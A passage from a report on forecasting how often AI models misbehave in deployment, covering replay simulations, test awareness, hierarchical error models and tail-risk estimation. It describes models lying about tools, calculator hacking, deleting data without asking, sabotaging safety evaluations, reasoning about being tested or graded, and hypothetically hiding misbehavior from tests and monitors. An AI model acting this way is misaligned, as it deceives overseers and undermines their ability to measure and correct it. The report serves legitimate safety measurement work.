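The second test compared the simulation with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI uses in its system cards. To convert failure rates on these prompts into field rates, the researchers fitted a straight line for each category, on log scales, through the test and field rates of three earlier models, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's field rate. The simulation was closer to the actual field rate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Before the researchers fixed a mistake in the converted rates, it had been closer in 8 (p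 = 0.006). They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory.

A line fitted to three points is also a fragile baseline. GPT-5.4 failed none of the challenging prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so its line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the field rate was 11.4. The March forecasts, the only ones registered for the release itself, did not significantly beat either baseline (p = 0.64 against the old rates and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts).

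### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation did better at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose field rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. The 13 cases pool three releases. Only four come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecast, and the simulation was right in all four. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% as though it applied to all 20 categories, for which the figure is 84%. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 disallowed-content cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

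The two methods disagree in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation is right each time. Three of the five concern extremist content, where no model failed a challenging prompt. The baseline couldn't predict a direction in those three cases because its test was too small or too easy to produce any failures.

The simulation was closer to the new field rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more with GPT-5.4, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a developer would have to sort categories by the forecast change instead. The simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's field rates in eight categories. Five of them moved in the predicted direction, but harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking rose when the simulation had predicted a fall. The simulation was closer than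 the old rate in four of the eight.

### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the software around the model differs from the real product, or because users of the new model write different prompts. After release, the researchers could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic:

forecast / field rate = (forecast / replay on own traffic) × (replay on own traffic / field rate)

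The first factor is the effect of using older prompts, and the second is that of the replay environment. The environment accounted for most of the error in the categories with the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 for calculator hacking. OpenAI suspects the main cause was sampling replies through different software from that used to serve users, and says it has since fixed this.

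The two factors can also cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and the older prompts raise it by 80%, the forecast is within 10% of the field rate by chance, and the next forecast may be further off.

A developer can estimate the environment's effect before release by replaying the old model on its own traffic. Replaying GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000 turns, a third below its field rate of 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the observed 63.4. However, this correction would have improved only four of the nine disallowed-content forecasts for which the study lists both rates, while making four worse and leaving the one for extremist content unchanged. The geometric mean error would have fallen from 1.48 to 1.39.

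The field rate also varies over time for a single model. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within the three earlier deployments. For the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, but for the quarter of categories that changed most, the change between models was larger. Some of the weekly variation comes from OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions during the deployments. The GPT-5.4 field rates cover only two weeks in March, while the newest prompts behind the forecasts date from the end of January. The researchers now think more recent prompts would have been better.

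They also say that more replays would help with failures too rare to appear in a million replays, but that no number of old prompts can reveal a failure that depends on an ability users of the old model never had. Evidence that replays catch new kinds of misbehavior comes from one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated search of the replays would have found it before release, but the behavior was fairly common.

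### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

A laboratory rate may be wrong because the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable various settings were to GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Two monitors also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning, one for statements that it was in an alignment test and the other for reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee it.

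| Setting | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

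The first column mostly reflects prompt format. The classifier picked up on exam-style questions and requests to write a file called solution.py, which don't necessarily change how a model behaves. The other two columns are more worrying because they show the model reasoning about the test while it works.

The 26.8% is a pooled rate from 15 sets of tests, and it depends heavily on one of them. That set, in which the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, accounted for about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 43.7%. Eight of the 15 sets had a rate of zero, most of them with about 300 runs each.

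Replays come close to real traffic on all three measures. Explicit mentions of an alignment test were less common in replays, at about 21 in 300,000 compared with about 54 in real traffic. A reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post about the study suggests that tool errors and other surprises make the model suspect a test, and that these are rarer in replays without simulated tools. If so, the gap is another sign that the replay environment was incomplete.

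### Coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and servers. An unreleased model with real access to those files and servers could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator can use the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only network services.

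A judge model measures realism by trying to pick the real ending from a pair, one real and one simulated. If it can't tell them apart, it picks the simulated one half the time. In a test on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information and 49.5% when it had all four sources of it. OpenAI says that when it replayed GPT-5.4 on its internal traffic, the rates of misaligned behavior were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

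### Forecasts for later models

The study's value depends on developers also checking later forecasts against field rates, which has proved difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) published replay forecasts, such as harassment in 56 of every 100,000 turns, and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that the replay software had since changed too much for a fair comparison between those forecasts and GPT-5.5's field rates.

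The July card reported harassment at 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. That is about a sixth of the April figure, but most of the drop must come from the change in measurement. Replaying GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the new software showed only two significant changes in disallowed content, a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in harmful mental-health replies. A sixfold fall in harassment would surely have been significant too.

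The July card measures the error of the replay environment by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. These figures exclude the error from using older prompts, so they are not forecast errors.

The July forecasts should be read cautiously. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests, so about two of 20 categories would reach significance by chance. The replays contained no calculator hacking, but this is only weakly reassuring because the replays of GPT-5.4 had nearly missed it too. If OpenAI's repairs to the software worked, the new zero is stronger evidence than the earlier near-zero, but only the field rate can confirm that.

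The evidence for coding agents comes closer to a check. In replays of employees' sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI says monitoring of real internal use showed increases "of similar magnitude", but the text doesn't give the rates for the replays or for real use. Some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the forecast easier than one made from the older model's traffic alone. The simulated endings were also less convincing than before. The judge picked them only 42% of the time, though that judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and a better judge may notice more.

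In July 2026 OpenAI also described a long-running model whose internal use it had paused after incidents. The company built new tests from those incidents and found that better results on them led to safer behavior in production. This finding gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it applies to tests built from failures that had already happened.

For the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, a forecasting simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many high-severity flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also reports that Astra's monitorability, meaning how much a monitor can learn about a model's behavior from its reasoning, is lower than Sol's. The graders for misaligned behavior read that reasoning, so they may miss more of Astra's misbehavior. If a grader catches 90% of events in one model and 60%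 in the next, the measured rate falls by a third with no change in behavior. Comparing forecast and field rates would not reveal this, because the grader misses the same kinds of events in the replays and in real traffic, and the two rates can agree while both are too low.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Because outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The mean multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent prompts. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would have the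 lower rate, slightly better than chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and field rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the field rate. WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations are older than the behavior. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Few WildChat conversations resemble an agent's task. About two thirds of the sample had two user messages or fewer, and 3% contained only a greeting.

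An outside auditor usually can't see a model's reasoning. In this larger test, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the mean error for misaligned behavior from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, and the two rankings of these models agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97). But both rankings come from laboratory tests, and they may agree only because both tests detect the same common faults. The ranking couldn't be checked against field rates for models from companies other than OpenAI, because companies can't share private conversations with one another. All the scored forecasts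 above come from OpenAI, which also wrote the graders and held the field data.

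## Hierarchical models that link laboratory and field rates

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 in the median category and by a factor of 21 in the worst. A developer preparing the next release needs to know how far each new forecast might be from the field rate. A *hierarchical model* can estimate this from past errors. It treats the errors for different behaviors and releases as draws from a shared distribution, fits that distribution to the cases where the developer has both a forecast and a field rate, and uses it to predict a field rate that nobody has measured yet.

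### The model step by step

For one behavior in one release, let p be the true laboratory rate and q the true field rate. The bottom layer of the model describes chance variation in the event counts. The laboratory count follows a binomial distribution with N_lab runs and probability p, and the field count follows a Poisson distribution with mean N_field · q. If events cluster by user or task, the beta-binomial distribution can replace both.

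The middle layer links the two rates:

ln(q/p₀) = α + β · ln(p/p₀) + u + v + w

Here p₀ is a fixed reference rate, such as 10 in 100,000, which makes α easier to interpret.

| Term | Meaning | When it is hard to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| α, the offset | At the reference rate, the field rate is typically e^α times the laboratory rate | With one release, α and v are inseparable |
| β, the slope | At β = 1 the ratio of field to laboratory rate is the same for common and rare behaviors. Below 1, it grows as behaviors get rarer | When few of the behaviors are rare |
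| u, the category deviation | An error that one behavior shows in every release | With one release, u and w are inseparable |
| v, the release deviation | An error that all behaviors share in one release, for example because of a fault in the test software | With few releases, its typical size is very uncertain |
| w, the remainder | An error specific to one behavior in one release | With one release, w and u are inseparable |

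In the top layer, u, v and w each follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Their standard deviations, σ_u, σ_v and σ_w, are the model's most useful output because they determine how wide the range for a new forecast must be.

A Bayesian fit estimates every term even when the data can't separate them, and then the estimates come from the prior. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes this point about its own priors. It fits a similar model to a leaderboard of nine benchmarks for AI agents, with terms for the language model, the benchmark and the *scaffold*, the software that turns a model into an agent. Benchmarks with no models or scaffolds in common leave parts of the data disconnected, and the priors can't supply the missing comparison. The same would happen if one developer published laboratory and field rates for harassment and hate, and another published them for lying about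 tools and calculator hacking. Nobody could tell whether a difference in the errors came from the developers or the behaviors.

OpenAI's data allow a partial test. Williams and colleagues list forecasts and field rates for nine categories of disallowed content in three releases. The geometric mean of the ratio of field rate to forecast was 1.33 for GPT-5.1, 1.42 for GPT-5.2 and 1.34 for GPT-5.4, so the releases barely differ. Within most categories, the ratio varied from release to release. For extremist content the three ratios were 1.5, 0.6 and 3.5, and for self-harm they were 0.9, 3.8 and 0.7. Only harassment was consistent, at 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7. A standard analysis of variance estimates both σ_u and σ_v as zero and assigns all the variation to w, perhaps a third of which is sampling error.

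The estimate of zero for σ_v is weak evidence about the next release. Even perfect measurements of three release deviations would give a 95% interval for their standard deviation that runs from half the estimate to six times it. The three models also belong to one family, and the forecasts for two of them were retrospective.

### Partial pooling

The model has to decide how much a behavior's own data should count against the data on all the others. *No pooling* uses only the behavior's own data. *Complete pooling* gives every behavior the same ratio of field to laboratory rate. *Partial pooling*, which a hierarchical model does automatically, takes a weighted average of the two on the log scale. The weight on the behavior's own ratio is

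σ² / (σ² + s²)

where σ is the spread between behaviors and s is the standard error of this behavior's log ratio. If the laboratory rate is well measured, s² is about 1/k for k field events.

Suppose earlier behaviors had an average log ratio of 0.25 (a factor of 1.3) with a spread of 0.5. The forecast for a new behavior is 10 in 100,000, and the field rate so far is four times as high.

| Field data | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
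|---|---|---|---|
| 4 events in 10,000 sessions (1 expected) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 40 events in 100,000 sessions (10 expected) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 400 events in a million sessions (100 expected) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

With four events, σ² and s² are both 0.25, so the weights are equal. With 400 events, the other behaviors barely affect the estimate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies such models to repeated runs of test items, says partial pooling gives steadier estimates than full pooling or no pooling, particularly when some items have far more data than others. The amount of data also varies widely across misbehavior categories, and the GPT-5.4 forecasts probably rest on anywhere from two or three events to nearly 700.

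The Challenging Prompts baseline, with its separate three-point line for each category, shows what can happen without pooling. Repeating the fit with the published rates gives slopes from −1.0 for sexual content to 0.8 for non-violent wrongdoing. Two of the eight slopes are negative, which means that a model that fails the test more often should misbehave less in the field. (The ninth category, extremism, had no test failures.)

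If all eight categories share one slope but keep their own offsets, the slope is 0.23. The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.4 rises from 0.7 to about 8 per 100,000, closer to the field rate of 11.4. The geometric mean error over the eight categories falls from 2.1 to 1.5. Nearly all of the improvement comes from that one category, as pooling tends to help most where a separate fit is badly wrong. A model that let the slopes differ slightly would probably give similar forecasts, because three points are too few to move a slope far from the average.

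Hierarchical models have become more common in AI evaluation since the UK AI Security Institute published a general framework for them in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with simpler methods. Methods that ignored how the data were grouped gave biased estimates, which could make two models look significantly different when they were not. Resampling whole clusters accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted with the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of more reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

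A developer can also test whether pooling is justified. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks with either a language model or only the internet. The analysts fitted statistical models with and without pooling across tasks, compared how well each predicted held-out data, and chose a pooled model that also allowed for differences in participants' skill.

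All these models describe test results. Linking them to field rates takes only one more equation, but fitting it requires field data, which few developers have published.

### Fitting the 20 GPT-5.4 pairs

The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the field rates that followed are enough for a simple version of the link. This version sets β to 1, treats the published rates as exact, and combines the other terms into one deviation per category. Each category then contributes one number, the natural log of the ratio of its field rate to its forecast. This is ln(206.8/198.2) = 0.04 for lying about tools, ln(63.4/36.5) = 0.55 for harassment and ln(35.2/1.7) = 3.03 for calculator hacking.

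The 20 numbers have mean 0.39 and standard deviation 0.80, so the typical field rate was e^0.39, or 1.5, times the forecast. The *prediction interval* for a new category is

mean ± t · SD · √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of categories and t is 2.09 for n = 20. The 1 under the root stands for the new category's own deviation, and 1/n for the uncertainty in the mean. The result is 0.39 ± 1.71, which corresponds to a field rate between 0.27 and 8.1 times the forecast. If the forecast for a new behavior is 10 in 100,000, the field rate should lie between about 3 and 81 in 100,000.

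The confidence interval for the average ratio is much narrower, from 1.0 to 2.1. A developer who used it for an individual forecast would be badly overconfident, because it doesn't account for differences between categories.

Calculator hacking accounts for much of the interval's width. Without it, the mean falls to 0.25, the standard deviation falls to 0.51, and the interval becomes 0.43 to 3.9. OpenAI says it has since fixed the likely cause, which is a reason to leave the category out. But calculator hacking's ratio of 21 is about five times the upper end of the narrower interval. Under a normal distribution fitted to the other 19 categories, a ratio that large would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 categories, yet it occurred in one of the 20 observed. A developer who drops the category is assuming that the next replay environment will have no fault of that size. Replacing the normal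 distribution with one that has heavier tails, such as Student's t, would keep the category in but reduce its effect on the interval for the others.

The simple version also leaves out sampling error. If the replays covered about 200,000 turns, the forecast for extremist content is based on only two or three events, and chance alone could change it by a factor of two or more. Averaged over the 20 categories, sampling error contributes about 0.09 to the variance of 0.63. Subtracting it lowers the estimated standard deviation between categories from 0.80 to about 0.74.

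Correlation between categories matters more. A reply that invents a search result could count as both lying about tools and fabricating facts, and a fault in the replay software can affect many categories. If the deviations had an average correlation of 0.2, the 20 categories would give about as precise an estimate of the average ratio as four independent ones.

Shared errors matter most when the developer moves from GPT-5.4 to another model. The offset estimated from GPT-5.4 includes that release's own deviation v, and the next release will have a different one, so the interval must include the variance σ_v² twice. If σ_v is 0.3, releases typically shift all ratios by a factor of about 1.35, and the interval widens from 0.27–8.1 to 0.22–10. If σ_v is 0.7, the typical shift is a factor of two, and the interval becomes 0.10–22. The three earlier means suggest that σ_v is near 0.3. However,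 OpenAI has since changed its replay software, and new software can have a different offset.

The laboratory rate also depends on the set-up. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates how much a system's measured performance varies between configurations by treating each system prompt or instruction format as one draw from a shared distribution. A developer who tested several set-ups could add the same kind of term to the model that links laboratory and field rates. The prediction interval would then account for the chance that the product runs with instructions unlike those in the test.

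### More sessions or more behaviors

A larger field sample reduces only the sampling error. With unlimited replays and field traffic for the same 20 categories, the standard deviation would fall from 0.80 to about 0.74, and the interval would narrow from 0.27–8.1 to about 0.30–7.2. OpenAI would have learned almost nothing more about how far off the forecast for a 21st behavior might be by grading 700 million conversations instead of 700,000.

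The number of behaviors with both laboratory and field rates matters much more, at least at first. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.8 and independent deviations.

| Behaviors with both rates | 95% interval for a new behavior, as a factor either side of the middle |
|---|---|
| 3 | 53 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | 4.8 |

Going from three behaviors to ten narrows the interval greatly. Beyond about 20 the gain is small, because the remaining width comes from the spread between behaviors, which only a better test can reduce. If the developer improved the replays until that spread had a standard deviation of 0.4, the interval with 20 behaviors would extend a factor of 2.4 in each direction.

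The standard deviation estimated from 20 categories has a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 1.16, which narrows as more behaviors are added. Estimates for a new model are limited by the number of releases compared, because 20 more categories from GPT-5.4 provide no information about how much the offset varies between releases. A developer with a fixed budget for human review should therefore spend less of it on the hundredth event in a familiar category and more on measuring both the laboratory and field rates for behaviors and releases it hasn't yet compared.

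### Generic rates and plant data in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have long faced a similar problem. To estimate the chance of a serious accident, they need failure rates for pumps, valves and emergency generators, but a single plant may have had only one failure of a given type, or none. They start with a *generic* distribution, built from the records of many plants, which describes how the rate varies between plants. They then update it with the plant's own record.

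Suppose the generic distribution for a type of pump is a Gamma distribution equivalent to half a failure in 100,000 hours, which gives a mean of 5 failures per million hours. A plant whose pumps have run for 300,000 hours with three failures has an updated mean of 3.5/400,000, or 8.75 per million hours, compared with 10 from its own record alone. If its pumps had never failed, the updated mean would be 1.25 per million. The half failure and the 100,000 hours come from the spread between plants. The more alike the plants are, the more hours of evidence the generic distribution counts for.

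The 20 GPT-5.4 pairs can serve as generic data in the same way. A Gamma distribution with the same mean and spread on the log scale has a = 2 and b = 1.03, where b is the number of events the forecast predicts. So for a new behavior, the forecast and the record of past errors together give about as much information as observing two field events where the forecast had predicted one. Leaving out calculator hacking raises this to about four events.

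This makes it easy to update a forecast after release. For example, a forecast of 1 in 100,000 predicts five events in a first field sample of 500,000 sessions.

- With 20 events, the updated mean is (2 + 20)/(1.03 + 5) = 3.6 times the forecast, or 3.6 in 100,000. The field data alone give 4.
- With no events, the updated mean is 0.33 in 100,000 and the 95% upper limit is 0.79 in 100,000. The rule of three gives a lower limit, 0.6, because it doesn't take into account that past field rates were seldom far below their forecasts.

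The updated estimate includes the forecast, so it can't also serve as an independent check on it.

The nuclear approach has a known weakness that also applies here. When rates vary widely between plants, the mean of the generic distribution depends heavily on its assumed shape, and the mean determines the expected number of failures. With a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale, the choice of shape makes little difference, with a mean ratio of 2.0 for a lognormal distribution and 1.9 for a Gamma. With a standard deviation of 2, the mean is 7.4 times the geometric mean for a lognormal and 3.0 times for a Gamma, and a few dozen data points are hardly enough to distinguish the two shapes.

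Pumps of one type are also much more alike than successive AI models. Pan and colleagues advise engineers to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because evidence from the earlier configuration may no longer hold. In a hierarchical model, this advice corresponds to a large σ_v. The model still uses the old data, but gives them less weight the more releases tend to differ.

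### Extrapolating to one in a billion

The link between laboratory and field rates is most tempting to use at very low rates, where it has the least support. Some estimates of catastrophic risk require rates near 1 in a billion, but the 20 forecasts range from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 295, and even the lowest is about 13,000 times too high.

Even if rare behaviors follow the same line as common ones, predictions that far out depend heavily on the slope. Fitting the slope β to the 20 pairs gives 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 1.02. At a slope of 0.80, the ratio of field rate to forecast grows by a factor of about 1.6 for every tenfold fall in the forecast. This hardly matters among common behaviors, but over five powers of ten it multiplies the ratio by about 10. The table shows what four versions of the model predict for a behavior with a forecast of 1 in a billion.

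| Version of the link | Typical field rate / forecast | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope fixed at 1, all 20 categories | 1.5 | 0.27 to 8.1 |
| Slope fixed at 1, without calculator hacking | 1.3 | 0.43 to 3.9 |
| Fitted slope, all 20 categories | 16 | 0.7 to 360 |
| Fitted slope, without calculator hacking | 3.3 | 0.35 to 31 |

With the fitted slope and all 20 categories, the field rate could be anywhere from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 2.8 million. At a million sessions a day, that is between one event every four years and one every three days. Sampling error in the forecasts flattens the slope a little, and correcting for it raises β only from 0.80 to about 0.83. The 20 pairs fit a slope of 1 almost as well, so choosing between a typical ratio of 1.5 and one of 16 depends on an assumption.

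A more basic objection is that the rarest behaviors may have different causes. Most of the 20 categories are everyday faults that occur in ordinary conversations, such as overstating certainty or complying with a request the model should have refused. A failure at 1 in a billion may require an unusual situation, such as an agent finding that it can switch off its own monitor, and perhaps a model that acts differently when it suspects a test. The link assumes that a new behavior is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that before seeing any data there is no reason to expect its ratio of field rate to laboratory rate to be higher or lower than theirs. We would expect a higher ratio for a behavior that the model conceals during tests, because concealment lowers the laboratory rate.

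Much of the gap between laboratory and field rates, however, comes from the test rather than the behavior. In the GPT-5.4 study, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors. A difference in how the software samples replies, or a shift in what users ask, could affect rare and common behaviors alike. If so, the ratio between laboratory and field rates should not change much as behaviors get rarer.

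The published data allow a short-range test of this. Suppose a developer had only the ten categories with the highest forecasts, from 15 to 339 per 100,000, and used them to predict the ten rarer ones, with forecasts from 1.3 to 12. With the slope fixed at 1, the 95% prediction interval for the ratio is 0.45 to 3.5. Eight of the ten rarer categories fall inside it. Extremist content, with a ratio of 3.54, is just outside, and calculator hacking, with a ratio of 21, is far outside. Such an interval should miss about one category in 20, so the link performed passably over a roughly tenfold range in rarity, apart from one severe failure. The errors were larger among the rarer categories, with a geometric mean of 2.1 against 1.4, but those categories had fewer events, so part of the difference is chance.

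The test provides little evidence about the remaining four powers of ten and none about concealment, since none of the 20 categories is a behavior that the model deliberately hides from testers. Williams and colleagues say that reasoning generally reveals intent today, but that later models may reason less legibly, skip steps or learn to hide what they intend. Graders that rely on the reasoning would then undercount misbehavior in both the laboratory and the field.

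A second cause can make the link badly wrong. Suppose a destructive action happens by ordinary mistake in 1 of every billion sessions, both in tests and in the field. The model also takes the action deliberately in 1 of every million field sessions, but holds back 99.9% of the time in tests. The laboratory rate is then 2 in a billion and the field rate about 1 in a million. The field rate is about 500 times the laboratory rate, and this ratio is about 60 times the upper end of the interval with the slope fixed at 1. More laboratory runs would only make the estimate of the laboratory rate more precise.

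A developer can allow for this by adding a separate probability that the link doesn't apply. For a forecast of 1 in a billion, the link with its slope fixed at 1 gives a mean field rate of about 2 in a billion. A 1% chance that a concealed cause produces a rate of 1 in a million adds 10 in a billion, for a total of about 12 in a billion. Five sixths of that total depends on the 1% figure, which is a judgment that data on ordinary behaviors can't confirm or refute, however many behaviors are studied. Raising the 1% to 5% would bring the total to about 52 in a billion.

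In that situation, a report is more informative if it gives the link's interval, stating the assumption that the rare behavior has the same kinds of causes as the common ones, and separately gives the probability that this assumption is false, with reasons for the estimate. Splitting the rare event into more frequent steps can shorten the extrapolation, but each step's rate still needs its own link, and a model that hides its intentions could hide them at every step.

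## Estimating laboratory rates too low to count

A test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing a misbehavior that occurs once in a million runs, and the zero-event bound is then 3 in 10,000. A laboratory can still estimate rates far below that bound because testers, unlike auditors of field traffic, can send the model the same prompt thousands of times, read the probability it gives to each *token* (a word or piece of a word), and alter the model so that it misbehaves more often. Researchers have used these options to build several estimation methods and have checked most of them against direct counts, though usually on small models.

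### Chances that differ from prompt to prompt

A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that any one response to it shows the misbehavior. The laboratory rate is the average elicitation probability over the test prompts. A rate of 1 in a million can therefore mean that every prompt has that chance, or that 1 prompt in 10,000 has a 1% chance and the rest have none.

One answer per prompt reveals little about these chances. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 random samples per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

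### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger set

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* uses the elicitation probabilities of up to 1,000 test prompts to predict the highest one among as many as 90,000. The method comes from *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

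ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from −2.44 at 1 in 100,000 to 0.37 at 50%. For many distributions, the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially at the high end, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring at least ψ) = a · ψ + b

The researchers fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores. They then extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the worst of n prompts.

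Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 prompts and these are the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities.

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | ln(share at least this high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | −1.83 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,000 | −2.12 | −6.21 |
| 3 | 1 in 5,000 | −2.14 | −5.81 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | −5.52 |
| 5 | 1 in 20,000 | −2.29 | −5.30 |
| 6 | 1 in 25,000 | −2.32 | −5.12 |
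| 7 | 1 in 40,000 | −2.36 | −4.96 |
| 8 | 1 in 50,000 | −2.38 | −4.83 |
| 9 | 1 in 80,000 | −2.42 | −4.71 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | −2.44 | −4.61 |

Least squares gives a = −3.88 and b = −14.15. For the worst of 100,000 prompts, the logarithm of the share is −11.51, so the score is (−11.51 + 14.15)/(−3.88) = −0.68. Converting back gives a forecast failure rate of p = e^(−e^0.68), or about 14%, for that prompt, although no test prompt failed more than once in 500 attempts.

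The forecast depends heavily on the top score. If the worst test prompt had failed once in 1,000 attempts, the forecast would be 8%, and if it had failed once in 100, about 42%.

The fitted line also gives an estimate of the average rate, which is what a field check measures. The 1,000 test prompts have an average elicitation probability of about 2.7 in a million. For 100,000 prompts, the line implies an average of about 13 in a million, five times as high. In this example, most of the average rate comes from prompts so rare that a set of 1,000 would usually contain none of them.

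### How close the forecasts came

Counting would take hundreds of millions of runs to measure elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 prompts. In most of its tests, Anthropic instead chose one specific harmful sentence per topic and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. The sentence's probability is a stand-in for the probability of the misbehavior, because a model could express the same content in many other ways.

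These tests used four models and forecast from 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a normal distribution.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which is much larger than these shares suggest. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those off by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of the largest misses may concern very small probabilities. When 1,000 prompts were used to forecast the chance that at least one answer in a large deployment would match the chosen sentence, the forecasts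 were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring the misbehavior itself. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that indicated the misbehavior. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. But the experiment covered only topics where some of the model's answers in testing had already contained the keyword.

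Anthropic tested extrapolation over at most three powers of ten and argues that reaching billions of prompts would require extrapolating only slightly further. In the worked example, the line gives 83% for the worst of a billion prompts, but nobody has checked an extrapolation that long. In a related experiment, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, by more as the extrapolation got longer.

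### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Extreme-value forecasting needs the elicitation probabilities as inputs. *Importance sampling* can estimate them more cheaply than counting, by sampling from a *proposal model* that misbehaves often and then correcting for the exaggeration. The tester draws k answers from the proposal model, labels each with h (1 for misbehavior, 0 otherwise), and calculates

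estimated rate = (1/k) · Σ w · h

w = (answer's probability under the real model) / (answer's probability under the proposal model)

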